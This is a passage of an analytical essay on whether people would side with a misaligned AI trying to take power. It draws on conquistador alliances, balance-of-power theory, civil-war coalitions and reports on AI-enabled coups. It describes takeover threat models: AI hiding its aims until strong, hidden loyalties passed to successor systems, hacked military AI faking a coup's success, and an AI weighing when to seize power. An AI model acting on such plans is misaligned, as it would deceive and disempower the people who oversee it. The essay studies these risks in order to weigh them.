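Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, an independent state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. He reached its border on 2 September 1519, and the two sides fought on and off for three weeks before becoming allies (Hassig 2016). Retreat might have been safer for Cortés, but according to HistoryNet, a show of weakness would have driven away the Totonacs, a coastal people who had already sided with him.

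The Tlaxcalans then made a truce, hoping to defeat the Aztecs and raise their own kingdom, according to Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*. The University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* records that their rulers offered daughters in marriage to seal the alliance. This was more balancing than bandwagoning, because Tlaxcala backed a small foreign force against the Aztec empire, the strongest power in the region. An AI's first human allies might similarly join it because they feared another country more than they feared the AI.

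Another reason, according to Carballo, is that states in the region expected a conqueror to collect taxes and leave local rulers, religion and trade mostly alone, and the Tlaxcalans had no reason to think the Spaniards would be different. They probably thought they were using Cortés. A government that accepted an AI's technology might similarly think it had hired a useful contractor.

### How the other cities changed sides

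The rest of the region didn't rush to join Cortés after Tlaxcala did. He entered Tenochtitlan, took Montezuma hostage and ruled through him for some months. In the summer of 1520 the Mexica, the people of the city, drove him out, killing hundreds of Spaniards and probably thousands of Tlaxcalans. Tlaxcala took in the survivors and went on supporting them, though an ally who cared only about being on the winning side would have left Cortés then. The Tlaxcalans may have calculated that the Mexica would never forgive them.

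Elsewhere, as Kokotajlo acknowledges, many cities stayed loyal to Tenochtitlan, some tried to remain neutral, and some joined Cortés and later abandoned him. Bueno Bravo (2015) also distinguishes between the peoples who backed Cortés from the beginning and those who deserted the Mexica later.

Two of the later switches show how this happened. Tetzcoco was one of the three cities that ruled the empire together, and its prince Ixtlilxochitl brought men to Cortés in an alliance that *The Native Conquistador* (Penn State University Press) describes as decisive. The account is by the prince's great-great-grandson, who had reason to play up his importance, but losing part of Tetzcoco meant that the empire's leadership had split. At Chalco, in early 1521, Tlaxcalan, Tetzcocan and Spanish troops first had to beat a Mexica army in open country. Cortés then made two sons of Chalco's previous ruler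 the rulers of Chalco and nearby Tlalmanalco, according to Noticonquista (2021), a history project of the National Autonomous University of Mexico. Chalco changed sides after a military victory and a change of leadership, and a prediction of who would win the war would not have been enough to bring it over.

Expectations did matter during the siege of the capital, which began in late May 1521. On 30 June the Mexica won a battle, captured dozens of Spaniards and sacrificed them. Spanish accounts say that Mexica priests promised the rest would be dead within days, and that most of the allies went home. When the deadline passed and the Spaniards were still there, the allies came back. This resembles the "fog of coup" that Singh describes in Accra.

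Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August 1521, almost 28 months after Cortés landed. According to an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, campaigns in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years. The Tetzcocans and other former subjects partly revived the empire for a time before it slowly became a Spanish colony.

Shulman says that the Spaniards gradually subjugated all their allies, and Kokotajlo says that the Spaniards broke their treaties. Carballo gives a more mixed account of Tlaxcala, which kept some self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century, partly by presenting itself to the Spanish king as having always been loyal. Its painted history leaves out the battles of September 1519 and shows local people giving Cortés turkeys. The Tlaxcalans gained some privileges by joining the winning side, but they had expected to run the region,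 and within a generation they were petitioning a foreign king.

### Disease and disorder

Kokotajlo's early readers told him he had underrated disease. Smallpox spread through central Mexico in 1520, and an epidemic had killed the Inca emperor and set off the civil war under way when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first accepted the criticism and added a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." After reading three long histories, he withdrew the caveat and wrote that his original claims were correct.

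He is right about the numbers. Even if disease killed nine in ten people in an empire of several million, the survivors would still vastly outnumber 500 men. The Tlaxcalans caught smallpox too, and lost leaders to it. But an epidemic also kills commanders and heirs without warning, and a state that loses its chain of command may be unable to use its remaining soldiers. Five hundred invaders can do much more against an army that can't coordinate.

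The order of events in Mexico doesn't show whether Cortés needed smallpox to win. He entered the capital and controlled its emperor before the epidemic, so he didn't need the disease to get that far. But he lost the city before smallpox had weakened it and retook it afterwards, when he also had more allies and a small fleet of warships. Afonso had no help from plague or civil war, so he is Kokotajlo's best answer to the critics, but he was only trying to hold ports. Kokotajlo gives no example of a small force conquering an entire empire that was healthy and united.

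The Aztec empire was still intact when Cortés landed, though many of its subjects resented it. Kokotajlo could reasonably say that most large states have resentful subjects and hostile neighbours, and that an AI would find plenty of both today. Shulman's scenario also begins with distrust between great powers. On their view, the disorder an AI would need is common, or the AI could cause it.

### Conquerors who failed

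The conquistadors are also a biased sample if they are famous because they won. Kokotajlo replies that three such conquests from one small part of Europe within about 30 years are unlikely to be luck. He adds that he had never heard of Afonso until he guessed that there must be a third case and went looking. His correct guess is some evidence for his view, but he was searching for a successful conqueror, so he was unlikely to find the failures.

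When somebody asked Kokotajlo about failures after his talk, he guessed that between six and twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas and mostly starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly done the same. He also pointed out that the Americas had only two great empires, and both fell. Europeans did less well against other opponents. The Maya, who had no single capital or emperor to capture, held out much longer, and the Spaniards didn't take their last independent kingdom until 1697. A Chinese fleet defeated the Portuguese off Guangdong in 1521. Kokotajlo's cases show that a small force can sometimes win this way, but working out how often would require a list that included the expeditions that starved.

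The conquistadors' advantage in experience may also be harder for an AI to repeat. Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Governments today would probably hear about an AI's first broken promise within days, unless it controlled the news. And the AI would have no earlier AI conquest to copy. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence could make up for this, but none of his cases tests that idea.

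### Bengal and Chile

Patel added the East India Company to the list, and its victory in Bengal looks more like a coup than the conquest of Mexico does. In 1757 Robert Clive, an officer of the company, secretly arranged for Mir Jafar, who commanded the Bengali ruler's army, to betray the ruler at the battle of Plassey. Most of the army stood aside. The company made Mir Jafar the new ruler and removed him three years later.

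Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses Chile's 1973 coup as a precedent for sudden loss of control. President Salvador Allende's coalition raised its share of the vote from 36% in 1970 to 44% in March 1973. Six months later the armed forces overthrew him, and a 17-year dictatorship followed. In Chin's account, an established system quickly lost control to a group with different aims, in a way that was hard to prevent or reverse. Humans carried out the whole coup, as Chin notes, but a capable enough AI might one day organise something similar remotely.

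Allende's defeat was quick because the heads of the armed forces backed it and could order their troops to act. In June 1973 a tank regiment had attacked the presidential palace without their support, and the army's commander, who was loyal to Allende, put the revolt down within hours. An AI working from a distance would start without even a regiment. It would first have to win over the generals, and Chin does not explain how. The threats and offers Shulman describes are one possible way.

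## The view that rivals divide, balance and bargain

Political scientists have long argued about whether a state that grows powerful attracts followers or makes enemies. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), held that it mostly makes enemies. No world government protects states from each other, so each must look after its own survival, and the strongest state is the one best able to take away the others' independence. States that can choose therefore tend to join the weaker side. McCallion (2024), in *Grand Strategy*, calls this "external" balancing, and calls it "internal" balancing when a state builds up its own capabilities. If governments reacted to a powerful AI in either way, its early successes would bring it more opponents than supporters.

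Stephen Walt revised the theory in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), because strength alone didn't explain who sided with whom. Western Europe allied with the United States after 1945 even though the Soviet Union was weaker. Walt argued that states balance against whoever threatens them most, and that the threat depends on a rival's total strength, how near it is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. He studied Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979 and found much more balancing than bandwagoning. If he is right, an AI that hid its aims could become very strong before anyone thought of balancing against it.

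Randall Schweller replied in a 1994 article, *Bandwagoning for Profit*, that Walt had looked mainly at states under threat. A state that feels safe may join the likely winner to share the gains. Mussolini, for example, declared war on France on 10 June 1940, when Germany had nearly beaten it. Since some states want to avoid losses and others want to make gains, the same rising power can provoke both balancing and bandwagoning. Shulman expects an escaped AI to approach governments that are behind in the AI race, and these have a lot to gain.

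### How often balancing has worked

The end of the Cold War was an awkward test for Waltz because it left the United States without an equal. He expected other great powers to restore the balance soon, according to *Unrest Assured* (2011), and William Wohlforth challenged that expectation in 1999. No balancing coalition formed, and Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth treat its absence as a central puzzle in *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*. Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks explained it by arguing that once one state's lead passes a certain threshold, the usual constraints on it largely stop working, as Stuenkel (2015) recounts in a review of their book. Another possible explanation, from Walt's theory, is that oceans separate the United States from the other great powers, which mostly worry more about their neighbours. An AI running in data centres around the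 world would not have that distance from anyone.

History before modern Europe fits Waltz's theory less well. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) present eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years. They found that one state regularly came to dominate its neighbours, and that where none did, balancing was seldom the main reason. Threatened states often tried to balance, but each wanted to leave the effort to the others, rulers were reluctant to copy a rival's reforms if these would weaken them at home, and it was often unclear which state was the greatest threat.

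Balancing failed completely in China in the third century BC. Six large states had allied several times against a seventh, Qin, but Qin broke up the alliances with bribes and separate deals. Between 230 and 221 BC it conquered the six one after another. Qi, the last to fall, had stood aside while Qin conquered the others.

Wohlforth and colleagues argue that conquerors did face limits, because conquered territory was difficult to govern and new powers arrived from outside the region. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007) develops the argument through cases that include Assyria and the rise of Rome. Neither limit would help much against an AI. An AI that could copy itself would have as many administrators as its computers could run, and there are no undiscovered states left to join its opponents.

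These findings count against the strong claim that balancing reliably prevents dominance. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), a political scientist's review of four books on the subject, reaches a similar verdict but allows that a weaker version might be defensible. Balancing also took a long time to fail. Even Qin, whose final conquests were quick, had been gaining on its rivals for more than a century.

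### Large enough to win, small enough to share

Groups other than states also turn on the strongest. The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that politicians fighting over a fixed prize form a minimum winning coalition, the smallest alliance able to win, because an extra member would only take a share of the prize.

Suppose three armed groups, A, B and C, are fighting for control of a country. An alliance wins if it has more than half of the total strength, and its members divide the country in proportion to the strength each brought.

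| | A | B | C | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 45 | 30 | 25 | B and C ally against A |
| After A loses ground, mostly to B | 30 | 42 | 28 | C leaves B and joins A |
| If A recovers and pulls ahead | 54 | 26 | 20 | B and C seek terms from A |

At the start, C would get 36% of the country by winning with A and 45% by winning with B, so it joins B. B also does better with C than with A, so the two weaker groups gang up on the strongest out of greed alone. Once they have beaten A back, B is the strongest. C would now get 40% by winning with B and 48% by winning with A, so it switches sides. The war starts again, and could go on like this until one group holds more than half of the strength. The other two can then no longer win together, and the best they can hope for is decent treatment.

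Fotini Christia's *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012) applied Riker's idea to civil wars and added what theorists call a commitment problem. Nobody can make the winners keep their promises to each other, so a weak partner in a winning alliance may be purged as soon as the war ends. A weak group would therefore often rather change sides and prolong the war than win it beside a much stronger ally. Christia expects bandwagoning only when one group looks likely to win outright.

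### Afghanistan and Bosnia

Christia spent two years doing fieldwork in Afghanistan and Bosnia, and interviewed warlords and former Taliban leaders. In the war that followed the fall of Afghanistan's Soviet-backed government in 1992, the general Abdul Rashid Dostum first allied with the commander Ahmad Shah Massoud and then fought him. Abdul Ali Mazari fought Gulbuddin Hekmatyar and later fought beside him. Christia (2012), in *The Afghan Intra-Mujahedin War, 1992–1998*, concludes that switching sides decided the war's major outcomes more than fighting did.

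In May 1997 the Uzbek leader Abdul Malik Pahlawan made a power-sharing deal with the Taliban, which let them march into the northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif. Two days later he decided that his group would get less power than he had hoped, so he joined two other ethnic groups and drove the Taliban out in a bloody battle, according to MIT News' *How civil wars evolve*. His switch from bandwagoning to balancing only delayed the Taliban. By the autumn of 1998, after several years of balancing among the Afghan groups, they held almost 90% of the country, and many of their fighters had come over from other groups.

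Christia also collected data on 53 civil wars that had more than two sides and at least 1,000 battle deaths. Alliances changed at least once in 45 of them and three or more times in 27. In all but six wars, at least one of the original groups split. Alliances changed less often where one side, usually the government, was much stronger than the rest, which fits her theory because a small change in strength then makes no difference to who can win. The average war had about one change of alliance every three years, whereas officers in a coup may all choose sides within a day.

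Christia's critics accept much of this but doubt how widely it applies. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* (McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues, 2013), which discussed the book with Christia, the reviewer Costantino Pischedda pointed out that relying on a bare majority is risky in a war. A larger alliance wins sooner and can survive the loss of a member, so a group that wants to limit the damage from fighting may stay in an alliance bigger than it needs. Christia answered that for a weak group, the risk of being destroyed by its own ally may be worse than the damage from further fighting.

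Pischedda thought Bosnia didn't fit Christia's theory. In 1992 the Muslims and Croats fought together against the Serbs, the strongest side, as the theory predicts. In 1993 they fought each other, though the Serbs were by then even stronger. They made peace in 1994, which Pischedda attributed to heavy American pressure. Christia replied that by 1993 local commanders were responding to the balance of power in their own regions, but she conceded that more research is needed on when the regional balance matters more than the national one. If nobody can say in advance which balance matters, it is easy to find one that fits the theory afterwards.

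He also listed wars in which weak rebel groups fought each other while fighting a far stronger government. By 1956 France had 400,000 troops in Algeria against perhaps 20,000 regular fighters of the National Liberation Front, yet the Front was also wiping out a rival independence movement. Pischedda suspects that such groups want to lead the resistance, partly because the winner can absorb the loser's supporters. Christia's theory is about probabilities, so a list of exceptions doesn't refute it. But the exceptions are a reason to doubt that a powerful AI would unite its opponents, who might spend the crucial months fighting over who should lead.

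Loyalty can also make people slower to switch sides. Another reviewer, Zachariah Mampilly, was in eastern Sri Lanka when the Tamil Tigers' commander there broke away in 2004. Many of the commander's fighters refused to follow him, and the two factions killed each other in large numbers. Paul Staniland noted that Massoud kept fighting the Taliban while others defected or fled. If officials and soldiers behaved like these fighters, a president who struck a deal with an AI could not be sure that the country would follow.

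### Barnett's case for trade under law

Christia's groups have no court to enforce their bargains. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, expects that AI systems will have courts and so will mostly bargain. He disputes the idea that an AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all others, and then use it to seize the world. He grants that some AI systems will have values unlike ours and will hide them while they are weak. But he thinks they will go on compromising and trading under laws descended from today's, and that humans will keep legal rights and perhaps a good deal of property even if they end up with little power.

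Part of his case is that wealth among individuals, revenue among businesses and power among nations are all very unequal, but one actor rarely holds more than about 80% of the total. He expects several AI developers to produce systems that compete with each other, and he expects any improvement in the systems' ability to combine to come gradually, so that people would notice and could pull back. That last expectation depends on whether AI systems would act as one side.

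The comparison classes are open to dispute. Inside most countries, a single government holds nearly all of the armed force. A commenter who disagreed with Barnett suggested looking at species, one of which has come to dominate the rest. The regional systems that Wohlforth and colleagues studied, which are closer to Barnett's example of nations, often ended with one state dominating the others.

Barnett also argues that takeover would be a poor choice even for an AI able to manage it, because war is wasteful and risky. Suppose an AI had an 80% chance of winning a war against humanity, and the war would destroy a fifth of everything worth having. On average, fighting would then get the AI 64% of the present total (an 80% chance of the remaining 80%) and humanity 16%. Any peaceful division that gives the AI between 64% and 84% is better for both than war. The range is wider if the AI dislikes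 risk.

Barnett says that human weakness would make us easier for an AI to defeat, but would also leave it little to gain by doing so. The arithmetic partly supports him. If the AI were certain to win and the war would destroy only 1% of everything, it would still accept a deal that gave it more than 99%. But humanity would then get less than 1%, which might be enough to live comfortably if AI made the world vastly richer, but would leave almost no margin for error. The commenter who raised the example of species also thought that the damage from a war on Earth might be trivial to an AI that could go on to build throughout the solar system.

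Barnett put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within 50 years at perhaps 10%, and thought a takeover might be much more likely in the very long run.

### Finnveden's reply

Lukas Finnveden, another researcher on AI risk, answered that the AI might not have time to bargain. Humans hold most wealth and power today, and they could use AI systems to keep it if they learned how to make those systems reliably share their aims. Powerful AI might help them learn this quickly. A misaligned AI that found itself ahead would therefore suspect that it would lose its lead unless it acted soon.

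In the example above, suppose the AI expects its chance of winning a war to fall from 80% to 30% within a year. Humanity could then expect 56% from fighting, so it would have no reason to leave the AI more than 44%, whatever it had promised earlier. The AI can get 64% by fighting now, so it will fight unless the deal gives it something today that humans can't take back later. This is Christia's commitment problem again, except that here the stronger side fears a broken promise, because it expects to become the weaker one.

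Finnveden thinks it would be difficult to hand over a lot of power quickly, even if both sides wanted to. It isn't clear how humans and an AI could arrange for each to have a real share of military power. An AI that spent months negotiating would also lose the advantage of surprise. Finnveden sees a serious risk that if AI systems could own property but had no part in government, and accumulated more than 95% of all capital within a few years, governments would tax or confiscate it. Giving the systems a political voice might mean abandoning the principle of one person, one vote.

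Barnett rejected the assumption that misaligned AI systems would form a group with a shared lead to lose. But he agreed that Finnveden had identified a real problem in the speed of the change, and he called the other arguments he had heard for a sudden, violent takeover much weaker. He recommended giving AI systems legal rights and building institutions that can adapt before anyone has a reason to overthrow them, though governments may not do so.

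### Factions of AI systems

In 2023, after talking to Kokotajlo and others, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described what a struggle among many AI systems might look like. He assumed that AI would improve quickly but without sudden jumps, so no single system could get far ahead of the rest.

In one scenario, between three and ten companies can train the largest models. All copies of a company's model share the same values, so the natural factions would be the OpenAI model, the Anthropic model and so on, each acting rather like an ant colony. These factions would make treaties with each other, as countries do, but would not need democracy or minority rights internally. Humans, with billions of competing aims, would bargain badly against them. If developers gave each system different values, the factions would be smaller and humans might find more partners. Kokotajlo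 was not very excited about encouraging this, since it would help only if a long chain of assumptions held.

Alexander also considered something close to Barnett's future, in which misaligned systems keep capitalism and the law because they find these useful. Humans might end up like Native Americans in the United States today, who lost a war and are often poor but have rights and some self-government. Kokotajlo gave something like this about a 5% chance of working.

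Alexander asked why Native Americans kept anything at all. One reason is that some settlers came to feel that destroying them would be wrong, but nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would have such scruples. Another is that Native Americans could do enough damage to make their remaining land not worth taking. Humans could deter AI systems in the same way for a while, but Alexander thinks this protection would run out as the systems' lead grew. The reason he found hardest to judge is that other minorities, who might be next, have an interest in defending everyone's rights, so "rights for all" becomes a focal point for people who want to keep their own. AI factions might instead agree to respect each other's rights but not those of humans, as Europeans often left out Native Americans when they made alliances with each other.

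Kokotajlo did see one bargain that would be harder to strike with a single all-powerful AI. A government or company could offer a reward, such as a data centre of its own, to any AI that admitted being misaligned. In a world of many factions, an early system might have no better option than taking the deal. His main worry was whether humans would keep their side of it.

Alexander uses his gloomiest comparison to explain why people might keep building AI systems they distrust. A native leader losing a civil war would offer the British a foothold in return for soldiers, and his opponent then had to make a deal with the French to keep up. Both could see that they were giving power to the Europeans, but whoever stopped first risked losing the war. The wars of the 1740s and 1750s in the Carnatic, in south-eastern India, followed this pattern, with the French and the British backing rival claimants.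 The British candidate won, and the East India Company took over the government of the region in 1801. Alexander imagines the United States and China handing key work to AI systems for similar reasons.

Having two sets of outsiders can be no safer than having one, even though each can check the other. In the Carnatic, the competition between them only brought more foreign troops. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria avoided quarrelling over Poland by dividing it among themselves until nothing was left. Balancing among the strong can preserve all of them and still destroy whoever lies between them, so a stalemate among AI factions could be a total loss for us even though no faction won outright.

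### Leaving it to somebody else

Each government would prefer that another take on the burden of balancing. Game theorists call a simple version of this problem the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that any one government could stop a dangerous AI by itself, by giving up half of what it would lose if nobody did. A government that knew it was the only one able to act would certainly do so. If two governments could act and both reasoned alike, each would act half the time, which leaves a 25% chance that neither does. With ten, the chance that nobody acts rises to 46%.

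*Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026), a paper in *Rationality and Society*, tests a similar idea on dictatorships, that a large group of powerful insiders may let a dictator take more power because each expects somebody else to stop him. It uses 2,515 yearly observations since 1946 and measures resistance by the number of attempts by officers or party officials to replace the leader while keeping the regime. The army made fewer attempts where the ruling party was strong, and party officials made fewer where the army was strong. Party officials were also somewhat more likely to act where the army relied heavily on armoured vehicles, which make a coup harder for soldiers to carry out. This suggests that party officials acted when they could no longer leave the job to the army.

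The paper acknowledges that fear could produce much the same pattern, because an officer may hold back in case the party sides with the leader. A strong party may also watch its officers closely, which would reduce army coups even if no one were waiting for others to act. The data also leave out successful resistance that stops short of a coup. Still, free-riding and distrust would both make a group of strong opponents less formidable than it looks, and distrust between governments is common.

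Stopping an AI might also require several governments to act together, since the AI could move its work from one country to another. Each government would then have to be willing to bear its share of the burden and confident that the others would act.

### Whether there would be time

Balancing usually takes years. Hitler announced German rearmament in March 1935, but Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were not all at war with him until December 1941. By then Germany had conquered most of Europe, and the alliance could win only because its largest members were out of his reach.

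An AI's power might grow too fast for rivals to balance against it. Suppose an AI and its allies held a tenth of the world's strength and doubled their strength every six months, while everyone else's stayed the same. They would match all the others combined after 19 months. If their strength doubled every year, this would take a little over three years. Alexander expected the struggle between AI and human factions to fit into three or four years, because after that the AI systems would be too far ahead. The average war in Christia's study would have seen about one change of alliance in that time.

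Barnett would answer that gradual growth gives people warning. His critics pointed to climate change and the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments did little about dangers people could see. Warning did not help Qi much either. But governments have a quicker option against an AI than Qi had against Qin, since cutting off its electricity or chip supply needs no army and could take effect within days. They would have to agree that the AI was a threat while it still depended on them for both.

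## The view that human allegiance would not decide the outcome

A government can cut off an AI's electricity only while the people who run the power stations obey. Shulman expects an AI to win such people over, and Waltz would expect governments to unite against it, but both assume that human choices settle who wins. Some writers doubt this, because machines might take over the work of the soldiers and officials whose choices have decided coups, or people might hand over control so gradually that they never have to choose a side. Either way, humans could lose all their power without any bandwagon forming.

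### Coups without supporters

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument about soldiers and officials in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI. They begin by noting that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and all of these people can refuse. Mature democracies rarely see even an attempted coup, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In Singh's terms, this is a coordination game in which soldiers' expectations of each other protect the government.

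The report concerns AI far beyond today's, which could outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and could run robots that replace soldiers. The simplest way for a leader to use it would be to staff an institution with AI systems that obey him alone. In one scenario, tension with a rival power leads an army to rush to buy robot soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the makers train them to follow both him and the law without settling which comes first. The robots would then carry out some illegal orders that some human soldiers might refuse.

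AI systems' loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might tell the systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. Each generation would do the same to its successor, until systems secretly loyal to him were designing the army's weapons. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until they can act on them. According to Forethought, today's hidden loyalties are crude and easy to discover, and installing one in a prominent system would take so much skilled work that somebody would probably notice. That safeguard might disappear once AI did the research.

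A few people might also have sole use of the strongest AI. They could use it to hack an army's robots, or to design and build drones of their own. Raising a private army normally takes many workers and a long time, so a government would find out, but automated factories could build one quickly and without witnesses.

A plotter would need to automate only part of the army. Forethought points out that a few battalions were enough in some past coups, when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. But the human officers of the remaining units would decide whether to intervene, based partly on which side they expected to win.

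Granovetter's bell curve shows how robots could combine with human expectations to carry a coup. Suppose each unit of an army joins once a certain share of the army has joined, and that these thresholds average 25%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Without robots, about one unit in a thousand joins and no others follow. If robots that obey the plotters make up 7% of the units, joining stalls at about 9%. If they make up 10%, the share that has joined climbs to 13%, 16%, 21%, 37% and then 94%. The robots could not have beaten the other 90% of the army, but they gave the coup a start that no human faction could be sure of.

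In one of the report's scenarios, which requires no robots, plotters hack the AI system that advises the armed forces and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. This is what Singh calls "making a fact", done by a more persuasive means than a radio broadcast. So allegiance would stop mattering only in a heavily automated army. Until then, AI would mostly make it easier to get officers to back a coup.

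### When the AI is the plotter

Some of this changes if the AI is acting for itself:

| | A person is plotting | A misaligned AI is plotting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loyal workforce | A president or executive can demand one openly | Nobody would knowingly provide one, but copies of the AI may share its aims |
| Hidden loyalty | Somebody has to put it there | Unintended aims can arise in training, and the AI may pass them on if it helps build its successor |
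| Exclusive access | The plotter must keep other people away from the best systems | The AI always has its own abilities, but people can watch it and limit what it can reach |
| Legal authority | Often considerable | None, so it must deceive people or act through them |

The remedies also differ when the plotter is an AI. Forethought recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, but this would not help if the AI itself were plotting the coup. Auditing AI systems for hidden aims would help against both human and AI plotters. So would buying military AI from several suppliers, unless all their systems had the same fault. Forethought also wants developers to share powerful AI widely so that no small group has exclusive access, but sharing a misaligned system would only put it in more places.

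A person could also unknowingly help an AI take power. Forethought thinks that a coup using AI systems that hide their aims might succeed for a while, until the systems took power from the plotter. The plotter would supply legal authority and a familiar face, and the officials who rallied to him would unintentionally help the AI.

### When an AI would try

An AI's need for human help also depends on how far ahead it is. Barnett doubts that an AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to seize the world. The concept comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, uses it to explain when an AI would have reason to seek power. The AI must be able to make and follow plans, and it must care about results far enough in the future for power to be useful. It must also prefer its best plan for gaining power to its best alternative. Carlsmith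 thinks that preference depends on four things: how satisfied the AI is with the alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it fears a failed attempt.

Suppose an AI values success in taking power at 100, after allowing for anything it dislikes doing on the way. It values failure at −200 and carrying on with its work at 40. Trying is better when 100*p* − 200(1 − *p*) > 40, so it will try only if it puts its chance of success, *p*, above 80%. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage might put that chance at 99%. Trying is then worth 97, only 3 less than certain success. Dislike of particular methods also matters less, because an AI with many ways to win can pick one it doesn't mind. People could dissuade it only by changing what it wants or by making its ordinary work worth more than 97 to it.

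Without such a lead, human allegiance matters before any struggle begins. Soldiers who would resist and firms that would shut the AI down reduce its chance of success, and if it expects them to act, it may never try. But an AI could misjudge them, as coup plotters often misjudge armies.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible", but not obvious, that the first superintelligent system would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI improved extremely fast. Weaker AI systems would already have changed the world by then, and earlier models at the same company would have been working on its security. Rival companies might be close behind.

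All of these protections rely on AI, though. Carlsmith expects the world to reach what he calls a global vulnerability condition, in which people keep their power only because AI systems don't try to take it, or because constant effort stops them. Systems that were supposed to check each other might succeed in taking power if they worked together, or if each stopped taking orders for its own reasons. In the second case, there would be no leader for people to join and perhaps no single enemy to unite against.

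### How long AI would need people

Even an AI that could defeat every army might still need people to mine its metals and repair its power lines. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, proposed watching for the point at which AI systems could survive and multiply without any humans. She thought it might plausibly come within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she later debated the question with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. She thought self-sufficient AI more likely than not within ten years, while his median was 50 years and he gave it less than a 10% chance within 20.

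Lee's view comes partly from reporting on robots. Six years earlier he had seen small delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus and written that they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but they still aren't everywhere, although they needed no great technical breakthrough. He thinks humanoid robots have further to go, because they lack the dexterity of human hands and would need frequent, expensive repairs. Cotra suspects the bigger problem is their brains, which are improving quickly. She also thinks very capable AI might skip ordinary robots by inventing tiny machines based on biology.

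Part of the gap arises because Cotra talks about millions of robots, while Lee talks about 100 million or a billion. If the number of useful humanoid robots started at 10,000 and doubled every year, it would reach 10 million after ten years, 100 million after about 13 and a billion after about 17. *The Industrial Explosion*, another Forethought report, argues that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology, if AI had already automated all the thinking. But the doubling can start only when the robots are useful enough to buy, and Cotra and Lee also disagree about when that will be.

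They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines everyone in the chip industry vanishing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that AI companies badly want more chips, so they have good reason to train systems in this work. She adds that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

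Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently keep the world's AI systems running. An AI would not have to recruit them, because they already go to work and get paid. Most would carry on unless somebody told them what their work was supporting and they believed it. Those who did know would face a coordination problem of their own, because one electrician staying home would change nothing. A strike that cut power to a data centre might also cut power to a hospital. Grid engineers could stop a data centre within minutes, but a strike by chip makers would take years to have that effect, because the installed chips would first have to wear out.

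Cotra thinks it matters how many people an AI would need, because one that needed only a few thousand could rely on willing defectors or on threats. She imagines workers wearing head cameras and taking instructions from an AI through earpieces. Lee agrees that this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He doubts that thousands would be enough, because an AI that needs ore from a mine in Chile needs somebody at that mine.

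Cotra treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for an AI that wants to wipe humanity out. An AI that only wanted to rule could let people go on working, as dictators do. The order in which jobs were automated would therefore matter. If robots replaced soldiers before miners, an AI could force the miners to work, but if they replaced miners first, humans would still have the army. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* warns that rapid automation could also quickly give the leading country a decisive economic and military lead. That country's AI systems would then face fewer serious opponents abroad.

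### Losing control without a contest

People could lose power without an AI defeating anybody. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* recounts three ways the philosopher Adam Bales said this could happen. AI systems might rule people (domination), undermine people's ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or come to play the main part in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Only domination requires the AI to exercise power over people.

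Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, described a slow route of this kind, which they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought to function, so they have to keep people reasonably well and willing to contribute. AI that replaced people would weaken both kinds of influence, even if each improvement in AI were small.

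In the economy, people would stop earning wages as AI did their work, and would have less say in what businesses produced. In culture, AI would make a growing share of what people read and watch. Ideas that ruin the people who hold them have tended to die out because societies need productive members, but that pressure would end if AI did the work. States would no longer depend on human taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to please its citizens, as is already the case in some countries funded by oil.

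Some might reply that one of these systems would protect people from the others. For example, voters could make the state tax AI companies. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* answers that the same cause would be weakening all of these systems at once. The more people relied on the state to protect their incomes, the more it would matter that the state no longer needed them.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* expects this process even if every AI system faithfully serves its user, because each user would gain by handing over a little more control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over weapons might shrink in steps too small to notice until commanders had already given up their authority.

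### Is adopting AI a kind of bandwagon?

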